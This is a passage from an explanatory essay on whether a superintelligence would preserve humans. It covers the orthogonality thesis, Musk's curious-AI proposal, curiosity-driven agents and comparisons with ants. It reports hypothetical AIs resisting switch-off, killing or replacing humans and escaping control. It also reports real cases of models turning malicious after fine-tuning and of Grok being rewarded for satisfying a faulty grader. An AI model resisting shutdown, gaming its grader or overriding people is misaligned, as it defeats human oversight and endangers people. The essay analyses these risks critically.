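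Such an agent might not want the old species back if it could design new ones. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, published in September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working AI-designed genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team used models trained on trillions of letters of natural DNA to generate new genomes resembling that of one well-studied phage. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. One of these differed enough from every known phage to count as a new species by some definitions.

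This is some evidence for the worry that a superintelligence could replace living things with substitutes of its own, but it is still a long way from replacing a mammal. The phage used as the template has 5,386 letters in its genome, and a human has over half a million times as many. A phage also relies on the bacterium it infects for the machinery that copies it. The models could design new genomes only because people had collected so many existing ones, which is a reason to keep genetic records.

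### Running evolution again

If the agent had destroyed everything and kept no record, it might still try to recover life by simulating evolution. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computation evolution had done. Cotra multiplied the time since the first animals with neurons, on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds, by 10²⁵ operations per second for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment. The result, 10⁴¹ operations, was the highest of several estimates in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* of how much computation it might take to train an AI that transforms the world.

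Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) gives a rough figure of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Dividing one number by the other,

10⁴¹ ÷ 10⁴² = 0.1 seconds.

If that were the only consideration, a superintelligence would place almost no value on the billions of years of evolution behind life on Earth.

Cotra's estimate counts only the work of nervous systems, because she was asking what it takes to produce intelligence. It leaves out the chemistry inside cells, the growth of bodies, and the weather, food and predators that determined which animals survived. These were already part of the natural world in which evolution happened, but a simulation would have to compute them or use an adequate shortcut.

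A calculation by Landenmark and colleagues helps show how much difference this could make. If cells were reading all the DNA in the biosphere at once, they would read about 10³⁹ letters per second. Over a billion years that comes to 3 × 10⁵⁵ letters, and a planet-sized computer that spent one operation on each would need about a million years. Real cells read much less of their DNA than this, but simulating the chemistry would take far more than one operation per letter, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The tenth of a second and the million years differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁴, mostly reflecting how little anyone knows about what a good enough simulation would have to include.

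Even a perfect simulation probably wouldn't bring back the same life. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of one strain of bacteria in identical conditions. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical present in all twelve flasks from the start. Lenski, Zachary Blount and Christina Borland later restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages. The ability evolved again only from samples taken after about generation 20,000, which suggests that it depended on some earlier accident. Other researchers have since produced citrate-eating bacteria much faster under different conditions, so the change isn't as improbable as it first looked. But if twelve flasks of the same bacteria can evolve differently in a few decades, a second Earth would almost certainly not contain frogs or people.

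Whether this matters depends on what the agent wants. If it is trying to work out what kinds of alien it might meet, it could learn more from a thousand different reruns than from one Earth. If it wants something particular to Earth, it has to keep the original or copy it before it is lost.

### What a genome leaves out

An agent keeps living things rather than a record of them, such as a genome sequence, only if what the record misses is worth the extra cost. Cheaper sequencing widens the difference in cost, and better methods of rebuilding an organism from its sequence reduce what the record misses. Both changes strengthen the case for making a record and weaken the case for keeping the living things.

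AI-designed genomes slightly weaken the case for keeping both genetic records and living populations, since an agent that can design whatever it needs has less use for evolved genomes. But records could still be worth keeping after a much larger drop in their usefulness. Once a sequence has been made for $2,300, storing it takes only part of a hard drive, while a living population continues to need food and space, so even a very small chance of using the sequence may justify keeping it.

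Still, a genome leaves out a great deal. Cells control which genes they use partly through chemical marks that are not in the sequence, and Blaxter and colleagues want laboratories to store tissue and living cell lines as well as genomes for reasons like this. A list of genomes also leaves out much of what makes up an ecosystem, including how many of each species there are, where they live and which ones eat which. A forest put together from the list might collapse before anyone worked these things out.

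Some animals also depend on knowledge they learn from one another. When wildlife managers moved bighorn sheep to new ranges in the American West, most of the sheep failed to migrate. Their genes were intact, but they had no experienced sheep to follow, and their descendants took decades to learn the routes.

People depend on this kind of knowledge far more. A child grown from a stored genome would need carers to learn a language, and would speak whichever one they spoke. Books and recordings preserve a lot of human culture, and an agent could copy them even more easily than DNA. They preserve much less of the crafts that people learn by watching, or of the thousands of languages with hardly any written record.

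Individual minds are the clearest example of what a gene bank doesn't preserve. Identical twins start with the same genome but become different people. A human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, which is too little to specify each of the roughly 100 trillion connections between a brain's cells. A person's memories also depend on how those connections have changed over a lifetime. Bostrom calculates that a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second. But to simulate the people who actually lived, it would need the details of their minds. To bring back a particular person, an agent would need a copy of that person's brain as well as their genome.

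## Whether a more intelligent mind would be a kinder one

A superintelligence might spare living things because they were useful to it or because it thought killing them was wrong. If greater intelligence reliably made minds kinder, an agent would value human life more for its own sake as it became more intelligent, and nobody would have to build in that kindness.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways a more intelligent agent could become kinder. It might treat people well because it gets something in return, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake, perhaps by discovering moral truths or revising its own values. They thought none of these would be enough, or even likely, unless designers deliberately aimed for it. Their claim was that kindness doesn't follow from intelligence, so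 a kind superintelligence wouldn't prove them wrong.

### Kindness that pays

People make kindness advantageous by watching one another, rewarding help and punishing harm. In a talk reported by Lincoln Cannon (2010) in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Fox argued that they may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence. According to LessWrong's summary, benevolence benefits an AI only while humans are roughly its equals in power. Fox's example was how people treat horses, which can do little to an owner who mistreats them.

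Lincoln Cannon replied that the animal rights movement is growing. But it has grown because some people care about animals, not because horses have become better at punishing people. It is therefore better evidence that minds can come to value others for their own sake than that cooperation is advantageous. Other powerful agents might enforce good treatment of humans, but humans would then depend on those agents' reasons for doing so.

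A lasting disposition to keep one's word looks more promising. Someone who keeps promises only when it benefits them makes a poor business partner, so a person can gain by becoming someone who keeps them regardless. Bostrom describes an AI version of this. If others could inspect an agent's goals, it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, because others would then accept deals they would otherwise refuse. An agent that did this while it still needed people might keep its word long after it stopped needing them. But people would have to be able to tell a real commitment from a pretence, or the agent could get the same deals by pretending.

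### Why an agent might keep its goals

People sometimes behave well at first for the reward and later come to value good behaviour in itself. Fox and Shulman doubted that a sufficiently powerful AI would change in this way, because changing its goals usually makes an agent less likely to achieve its current ones.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is which would lead to more paperclips, and that is nearly always the goal it already has.

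There are exceptions. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, its captor will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because that will leave more paperclips in existence. Bostrom adds that an agent might want to become compassionate, or might delete part of its goals because storing that part took more resources than it was worth. Deletion could easily make an agent less kind, since a slight concern for people that hardly ever affected its decisions would be an obvious candidate.

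All this assumes that the agent has a definite goal and knows what it is. Fox and Shulman used a mathematical model of an ideal agent called AIXI, which maximises whatever reward function it is given and cannot revise it. Lincoln Cannon objected that natural minds, and even some computer programs, have competing goals, and that the context determines which one prevails. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what they value. If a trained AI is more like a person than like AIXI, its goals could well change, but they could change in any direction, so we would need a separate reason to expect them to become kinder.

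### Whether moral knowledge motivates

A more intelligent mind might be kinder because it could discover moral truths, if there are any. But if a superintelligence worked out that killing people is wrong, it is unclear whether it would have to care.

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. Someone who believes that a glass holds water will drink it only if they want water, and someone who believes that killing is wrong will refrain only if they want to avoid doing wrong. Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* describes their view that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so learning more should change what an agent wants, and rational agents' desires should eventually converge. The essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* applies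 this to AI, arguing that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its aims to match. But it takes some of the objections seriously enough to put the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50%.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out a stricter version of the argument, which he attributes to Häggström:

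1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence could know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

Häggström doesn't endorse the conclusion. His 2019 paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists moral realism as one of four challenges to the standard theory of AI goals, and he calls the criticisms "far from conclusive". The premises do have support among specialists, though. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject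 internalism. Many internalists also think that other desires can outweigh a moral motive. If so, a superintelligence might be somewhat reluctant to kill people but do it anyway.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive its moral beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or it might be very good at steering the world towards a goal but have a mind so alien that we would recognise nothing in it as beliefs and desires.

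Dung grants the strongest form of internalism and still rejects the conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating. An internalist would say the machine hasn't made a sincere moral judgement, because a sincere one would have motivated it. That affects only how we describe the machine, and doesn't stop anyone from building it or make it less dangerous.

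A machine could lack real moral understanding and still plan and invent far better than any human, which is all it would need to be dangerous. A Kantian may be right that such a machine isn't fully rational, but that wouldn't remove the danger.

### Reflecting on goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for AI danger relies on two meanings of "intelligence". An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a fixed end.

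Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent player of the board game Go. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would have a reason not to let anyone switch it off, and it might conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it can think about electricity and murder, it seems arbitrary to say it can't think about ethics.

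Häggström answers that the Go player could consider the idea that something matters more than winning at Go, but might reject it as false. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, and an agent whose only standard is winning at Go would find this idea just as wrong. The argument assumes that "matters" means "matters to the agent". A moral realist would deny this, and Häggström admits that realism leaves some of the argument unsettled.

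Dung's reply is better because it works even if moral realism is true. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still not want to act on their conclusions.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Someone could accept this and still expect most superintelligences to be kind. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that minds may learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations together, so that removing the moral part would damage the rest. Railton draws partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an unkind superintelligence is possible but hard to build, and the difficulty would matter more than the possibility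 to someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

### Petersen's argument from learning

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show that intelligence leads to kindness, relying mostly on claims that Bostrom already accepts. He starts by arguing that goals are vague. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the agent has used up all the paper and all the people. Designers can't settle every such question in advance, so the agent will have to learn what its goal is.

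This raises a problem because learning requires a standard of correctness. If the agent judged its final goal by a further standard, that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well the agent's beliefs and aims fit together. An agent using this standard would repair a goal that both required and forbade very small paperclips, for example, but coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself.

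Petersen then argues that an agent's goals have to be coherent over time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a character called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. To avoid this kind of conflict with itself, an agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks the agent's purposes are also continuous with those of the people who designed it. It would therefore consult their goals in working out its own, and they presumably wanted paperclips that hold paper. Their goals aren't sharply separate from other people's either, so the agent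 would end up looking for a coherent way to satisfy everyone's. Petersen thinks that doing this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step is the weak one. An agent protects its goals in its future selves because it has those goals now, and this gives it no reason to adopt the goals of whatever produced it. People know that evolution shaped their desires to make them reproduce, and they use contraception anyway. The step works better for an agent that is unsure of its goal and treats its designers' wishes as the best evidence of what that goal is. But designers would have to build it to do this, so its kindness would come from their design rather than from its intelligence.

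Petersen sees other gaps in his argument. A perfectly coherent Caligula seems possible, one who wants to maximise suffering and makes no mistakes about how to do it. A designer might also specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, leaving the agent nothing to learn about its goal. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. Six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about the same chance of all being true, so someone could find every step of his argument plausible and still think the conclusion is probably false.

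### Values learned from human writing

Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. Animals have many partly independent values, such as hunger, fear and attachment, rather than one quantity they maximise. These values evolved as stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

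Heylighen thinks that a mind needs these values to decide what is worth thinking about. A chess game with 60 turns and 30 possible moves a turn could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and a 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all against a single goal. Language models avoid the problem by learning which continuations people would find plausible, and they pick up people's values along with their knowledge. Heylighen says that a model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production would have zero probability of proposing to use human flesh. He concludes that a superintelligence wouldn't get rid of its plural values, because they are part of what keeps intelligence adaptive.

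The chess example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, avoided having to search 10⁸⁸ games by learning roughly which positions were promising, and it used that knowledge only to win. A superintelligence might likewise have thousands of rules of thumb about what deserves attention, all serving one final goal, and discard any that stopped helping. Heylighen makes a good case that intelligent agents need many instrumental values, but it doesn't follow that they need many final ones.

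He also offers no test of whether inherited values survive further training. He calls them "acquired preferences", which are less persistent than biological values, and accepts that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes. He thinks this would also make the model less intelligent, giving developers a reason not to do it. Dung is less sure. Developers can already train systems to excel at almost any reward function, and some video-game agents have learned to move in endless circles collecting rewards. It is an open question whether the same holds for the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

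Some evidence suggests that inherited values can change quickly. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. This fits Heylighen's view that knowledge and values are entangled in these models, but the entanglement didn't protect the values, because a small change in one place seems to have altered many others.

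Self-modification could narrow an agent's values even if the agent wanted to keep them. Heylighen gives the example of people who eat without restraint when hungry and remember later that they want to lose weight. If they could edit their own minds, they might delete the hunger when they were thinking about their weight, and so lose one of their values. An AI with conflicting values could do the same, and whichever value was dominant when it rewrote itself might become permanent. Bostrom warns that even a digital copy of a human brain could have its values corrupted as it was enhanced.

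Heylighen expects AI to stay helpful because developers and users select it for usefulness. But if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour the ones that spread fastest, and these could compete with people for electricity.

### A moral agent that does not favour humans

Even if the optimists are right and a superintelligence comes to care about what is good, it might not put humans first. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, argues that a mind able to take every creature's perspective would have no more reason to favour humans than to favour Aryans. He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living in their present form. Petersen's ethical agent would look for coherence among the goals of all creatures, most of whom aren't human. People kill more than 80 billion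 land animals a year for food, about ten for every person alive, and an agent that counted those animals' interests might want humans to live very differently.

Concern for new minds could be a bigger threat to humans than concern for animals. An impartial moral agent would weigh people against everyone else the same resources could support. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive could run a thousand equally happy digital minds. An agent that wanted to maximize happiness would have a reason to replace the person, but one that thought killing was wrong regardless of the benefits would not. Humanity's survival would then depend on which moral theory was true, or at least on which one the agent believed. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

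Oxford University Press's essay raises a problem for people trying to build a friendly superintelligence. To look after humans reliably, the superintelligence would have to know firsthand what it is like to have goals and relationships that can go well or badly, so it would have to be a rational agent. If the Kantians are right, such an agent's values could also change as it learned more. It might one day conclude that humans don't matter and reluctantly disregard them. An agent incapable of moral reflection would at least have no moral reason to give up whatever concern for people its designers had managed to give it.

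## The proposal to build an AI that finds humans interesting

Elon Musk has proposed a way to make a superintelligence want people around without teaching it morality. In July 2023, soon after founding the AI company xAI, he said in a live audio talk on Twitter that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports his argument that humanity is probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. A superintelligence that wanted to understand the universe would therefore prefer a universe with people in it.

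In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's reasons for preferring curiosity to morality. One was that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Musk also feared that an AI trained to be good could flip into its opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after a video game character who is the evil counterpart of the hero Luigi.

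Musk's AI would have understanding as its final goal, and people would matter to it as something to understand. The proposal resembles the claim that every mind needs life as a source of complexity, except that Musk would design the AI to seek complexity instead of trying to show that every agent must seek it.

Musk still makes this argument, though he now says that people won't stay in charge. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't. He gave his fullest restatement in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to be curious and has to exist to understand the universe, so he expects it to want intelligence to spread and last. He also expects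 it to be curious about where humanity is going, which it couldn't find out if humanity were gone. He called these probabilities, not certainties.

By July, Musk expected humans to lose control within ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October, he said that a curious AI would get more from a human society spread over several planets than from a dead universe, according to a Chinese transcript published by Huxiu (2026). He gave Tablet magazine a different reason for keeping humans in a December interview, summarised by the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (2026). He said that civilisation should keep them as a safety net because they have shown that they can survive on Earth, while digital superintelligence has yet to prove itself reliable. He added that the chance of a superintelligence killing everyone,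 or nearly everyone, was not zero.

### Whether a curious mind would keep people

A superintelligence would compare people with everything else it could study or build using the same resources, not only with rocks, as Musk usually does. Patel asked Musk why a superintelligence wouldn't find its own robots more interesting. Musk replied that wiping out humanity would free enough material to make only a tiny fraction more robots, all of them alike, and that the AI would lose the information humanity contains.

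This is the best part of Musk's argument because it addresses what an AI would give up by sparing people. If people use a tiny share of the available resources and another identical robot teaches the AI nothing, people don't have to be very interesting to be worth keeping. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that wanted variety wouldn't make the robots different from one another. He also points out that an AI that wanted to know where humanity is going could answer that question most easily if humanity were going nowhere.

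Alexander's main objection is that studying something is different from caring for it. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half the population happy and use the other half as a control group. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown.

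Leaving society intact may also be a slow way to learn about it. Alexander suggests that an AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulate people. The simulated people might be as crude as the citizens in the game SimCity, who have few traits beyond preferences about traffic. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy the originals because they are inconvenient, and eventually lose interest in the simulations too, keeping only a record, perhaps temporarily.

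The AI might not be curious about the parts of human life that people value. If fingerprints were harder to predict than cooking, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats to study their prints, and feed everyone sludge because cooking interested it less.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* and apply it to xAI's plan. They argue that an AI that loved symmetry would not treasure humanity for having roughly symmetrical bodies and making a lot of car wheels, because it could arrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical things. Even if it specifically preferred human symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources. They think the same is true of an AI that values truth or curiosity, and that people find those cases more convincing only because the words sound nicer.

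Musk's argument doesn't require people to be the most efficient source of interest, though. If each subject becomes less rewarding as an agent studies it, the agent will spread its attention across many subjects, just as a library buys many different books rather than many copies of the best one. Humanity then only has to be more interesting than the least interesting subject the agent would otherwise study. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence could invent a million subjects better than humanity, but nobody knows whether that is true. Their point about cloning is harder to answer, because an agent that wanted some humans to study would have no particular reason to choose the people now alive, or to let them live as they like.

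### Turning curiosity into a number

All this depends on what "interesting" means, and Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out an exact definition long before xAI existed. His idea was to reward an agent for finding simpler explanations of what it has observed. A simpler explanation lets the agent store its observations in less space, so the reward is the space it saves by learning:

reward = *L*(old) − *L*(new).

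*L*(old) is the number of bits the agent needs to store all its observations using its old method, and *L*(new) is the number it needs to store the same observations after learning something.

Suppose the agent watches a lamp flash red or green a thousand times. It can store each flash as one bit, so the record takes 1,000 bits. Then it notices that the colours alternate. If writing down that rule takes 50 bits, the agent earns a reward of 1,000 − 50 = 950. The next thousand flashes earn it nothing, because it already knows the rule. A lamp that flashed at random would also earn it nothing, since no rule could shorten the record. The agent therefore loses interest both in what it already understands and in what it can't learn to predict.

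Life looks like a good subject for such an agent, since it is full of patterns that nobody has found yet. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber said that AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation. He expected the interest to fade after that, which fits his formula, because the agent gets no reward from a subject it has fully explained. He denied that smarter machines would want to exterminate people, but granted that people have wiped out many species by accident.

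Schmidhuber thought simplicity could explain a taste for art as well as science. A symmetrical face takes less information to describe, because one can describe the left half and say the right half mirrors it. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he concluded that an AI seeking simple explanations would see humans as natural allies because they produce both science and art.

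Yudkowsky raised an objection with him after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. A pseudo-random number generator turns a short number, called a seed, into a long string of digits that looks random. An agent could build a device that printed the digits first and revealed the seed afterwards. Suppose the device prints a million bits from a 100-bit seed, and describing the generator takes 1,000 bits. Before the agent works out the connection, it needs 1,000,100 bits to store the digits and the seed. Afterwards it needs only 1,100 bits, for the seed and the description, so its reward is 999,000, compared with 950 for the lamp. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent could build enormous numbers of these devices and collect reward far faster than by talking to people.

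The trick may not work as often as they suggest. Schmidhuber's formula tests the old and new methods on the same record, which includes the seed. After the first device, the agent's old method already contains the rule for turning seeds into digits, so a second device of the same kind would earn almost no reward. But the agent could still earn reward without people by building devices that each hide a new kind of pattern, as long as the part of it that learns doesn't know the pattern in advance.

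### Agents that watched television

A simpler measure of curiosity is surprise. The agent predicts what it will see next and gets more reward the more wrong it is. Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Deepak Pathak and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), using 54 simulated environments, most of them video games. The agents often learned to play well even without seeing the score. One discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Dying usually sent the agent back to the beginning, which it had already seen, so curiosity gave it a reason to stay alive.

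The researchers then put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agents a remote control that switched it to a random picture. The agents could never learn to predict the next picture, so changing channels always earned them a reward. Similarly, if an agent predicts a coin toss, with heads counted as one and tails as zero, its best possible guess is a half, and the squared error is a quarter every time, however long it practises. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the exit, although some learned to reach it reliably after enough training.

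An agent could fall into the same trap without a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and two colleagues tested agents on a version of the game Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random. An agent rewarded for surprise often went back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

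To fix this, they had the agent predict something with no randomness in it. They fed each screen into a neural network whose settings had been chosen at random and then fixed, and the agent had to guess the output. It guessed badly for unfamiliar screens and well for familiar ones, so rewarding its errors encouraged it to explore. The new agent beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge without any demonstrations. But a television that never showed the same picture twice could still distract it, since every picture would be new.

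Nikolay Savinov and colleagues tried another approach the same year. Their agent stored the views it had seen and earned a reward only for reaching one many steps away from all of them. Changing the channel takes one step, so it earned the agent little reward.

Schmidhuber had seen the problem by 1991, when he proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, which it can't do for long with random noise. Kuno Kim and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020). Their agent could watch simulated objects that stood still, moved in regular loops, moved at random, or behaved like animals by chasing or playing peekaboo. It watched the animal-like objects more than an agent rewarded for surprise did, and it didn't get stuck watching the random ones.

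That is encouraging for Musk, since an agent with a well-chosen measure of curiosity did prefer something like life to noise. But the objects were only shapes following a program, and an agent that could satisfy its curiosity with those wouldn't need living things. The systems were also tiny by current standards, so they are better evidence about measures of curiosity than about how a superintelligence would behave.

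### Training for truth and curiosity

Even with a good definition, xAI would still have to get the goal into its AI. Alexander thinks this is the harder problem, because developers reward behaviour and can't choose which idea the system learns from it. He imagines an AI that finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and so seems to have learned curiosity perfectly. But its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children, because they would make the world more complicated. And if it measured interest by complexity, it might replace people with random noise.

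Most of what Musk has said about training Grok concerns accuracy rather than curiosity. He told Patel that an AI should start from true premises that don't contradict one another, and that developers should test its ideas against physical reality, which can't be fooled. He also wants tools for tracing a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin in training. Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did excellent physics, so being truthful about physics doesn't necessarily make an AI safe. An AI could also get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk answered that people deceive one another all the time, which is true but does little to address the objection.

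xAI's record shows how hard even accuracy is. In July 2025, after the company had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts, added a filter for hate speech, and said it was "training only truth-seeking".

The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026) reported in October that Musk said he had looked at Grok's training records and found that the grading program sometimes marked correct answers wrong. The model then kept searching for an answer that would pass. Musk said its reasoning read like that of someone with a gun to their head, and worried that a superintelligence might take revenge for such treatment. A more immediate worry is that in those cases xAI was rewarding Grok for satisfying the grader instead of finding the truth.

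Musk believes that lying is what makes an AI dangerous. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take its crew to a monolith but keep it secret from them, and so decides to deliver them dead. He concludes that developers shouldn't make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about a machine that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted, which is also the main danger with an AI told to be curious.

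His fear that moral training could flip into its opposite has somewhat more support now than in 2023, when Alexander found little evidence for it. The GPT-4o model that turned malicious after training on insecure code shows that a model's apparent values can change abruptly. But that training rewarded bad code rather than moral behavior. A curious AI might also be no safer, and Alexander jokes that it could flip into hating interesting cities and wanting to replace them with moon dust.

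He would rather developers trained AI to follow orders first. If Musk had an obedient AI, he could tell it to be maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he made it curious first, it might find the dissection too interesting to stop. Musk responds to doubts about his plan by saying that trying to give AI good values is better than not trying. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger, who points out that people could instead push for an international ban on building superintelligence.

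### What a defender could still claim

A defender of the proposal could make the weaker claim that curiosity helps, even if it isn't enough. Suppose an agent would lose one unit of value by sparing humanity, but would gain 0.6 from its curiosity about people and 0.5 from a slight concern for them. Neither would be enough alone, but together they come to 1.1, so the agent would spare humanity. Developers would then have to instil less concern than they would without curiosity, at least while the agent still had something to learn.

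The AI's interest in humans might last longer than Alexander expects. A rat colony does much the same things every year, but people keep inventing new technologies, arts and ways to live, and an agent that wanted to see what they did next would have to let them do it. People keep the most freedom in this version of Musk's argument, although such an agent would still have no reason to stop their wars.

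According to Huxiu's account of the December interview with Tablet, Musk suggested that AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. Robots, random noise and hidden seeds would be no substitute for humans under that goal, so it avoids the main objection to curiosity. It might still go wrong, for example if the AI decided it could produce more freedom by replacing the present population with a larger one. But it comes closer than curiosity to meeting Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that an AI must care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well.

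## How humans have treated species weaker than themselves

Humans are the only example so far of a species far more intelligent than the others around it, so both sides of the debate cite how humans have treated other animals. Optimists can point to the mountain gorilla, which armed rangers guard, and pessimists can point to the dodo, which humans drove to extinction.

### The anthill and the ants

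The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the pessimistic comparison in a Reddit Q&A in October 2015. In an answer reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), he said that the real risk from AI is competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric scheme probably doesn't hate ants, but if the scheme will flood an anthill, "too bad for the ants".

Schmidhuber draws the opposite lesson from ants. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that being smarter than ants hasn't led people to kill them off, and that all the ants still weigh about as much as all the humans.

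Older estimates of the weight of ants ranged from 5 million to 100 million tonnes of carbon, so ants could have outweighed humans, who contain about 60 million. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) explains why the range was so wide. Earlier researchers mostly started from a rough figure for all the world's insects, which its own author thought might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and multiplied it by the share that might be ants. In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues instead scaled up counts from more than 26,800 square metres of leaf litter. They estimated 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person, containing 12.3 million tonnes of carbon, about a fifth of the figure for humans.

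A separate survey, *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), gives a similar answer. It puts the dry weight of insects, mites and similar creatures in the soil at about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about 10%. Roughly half of dry weight is carbon, so these ants contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon. Schmidhuber's claim therefore looks too high by a factor of about five, although Fayle and Klimes expect the estimate for ants to rise as researchers sample more soil and treetops.

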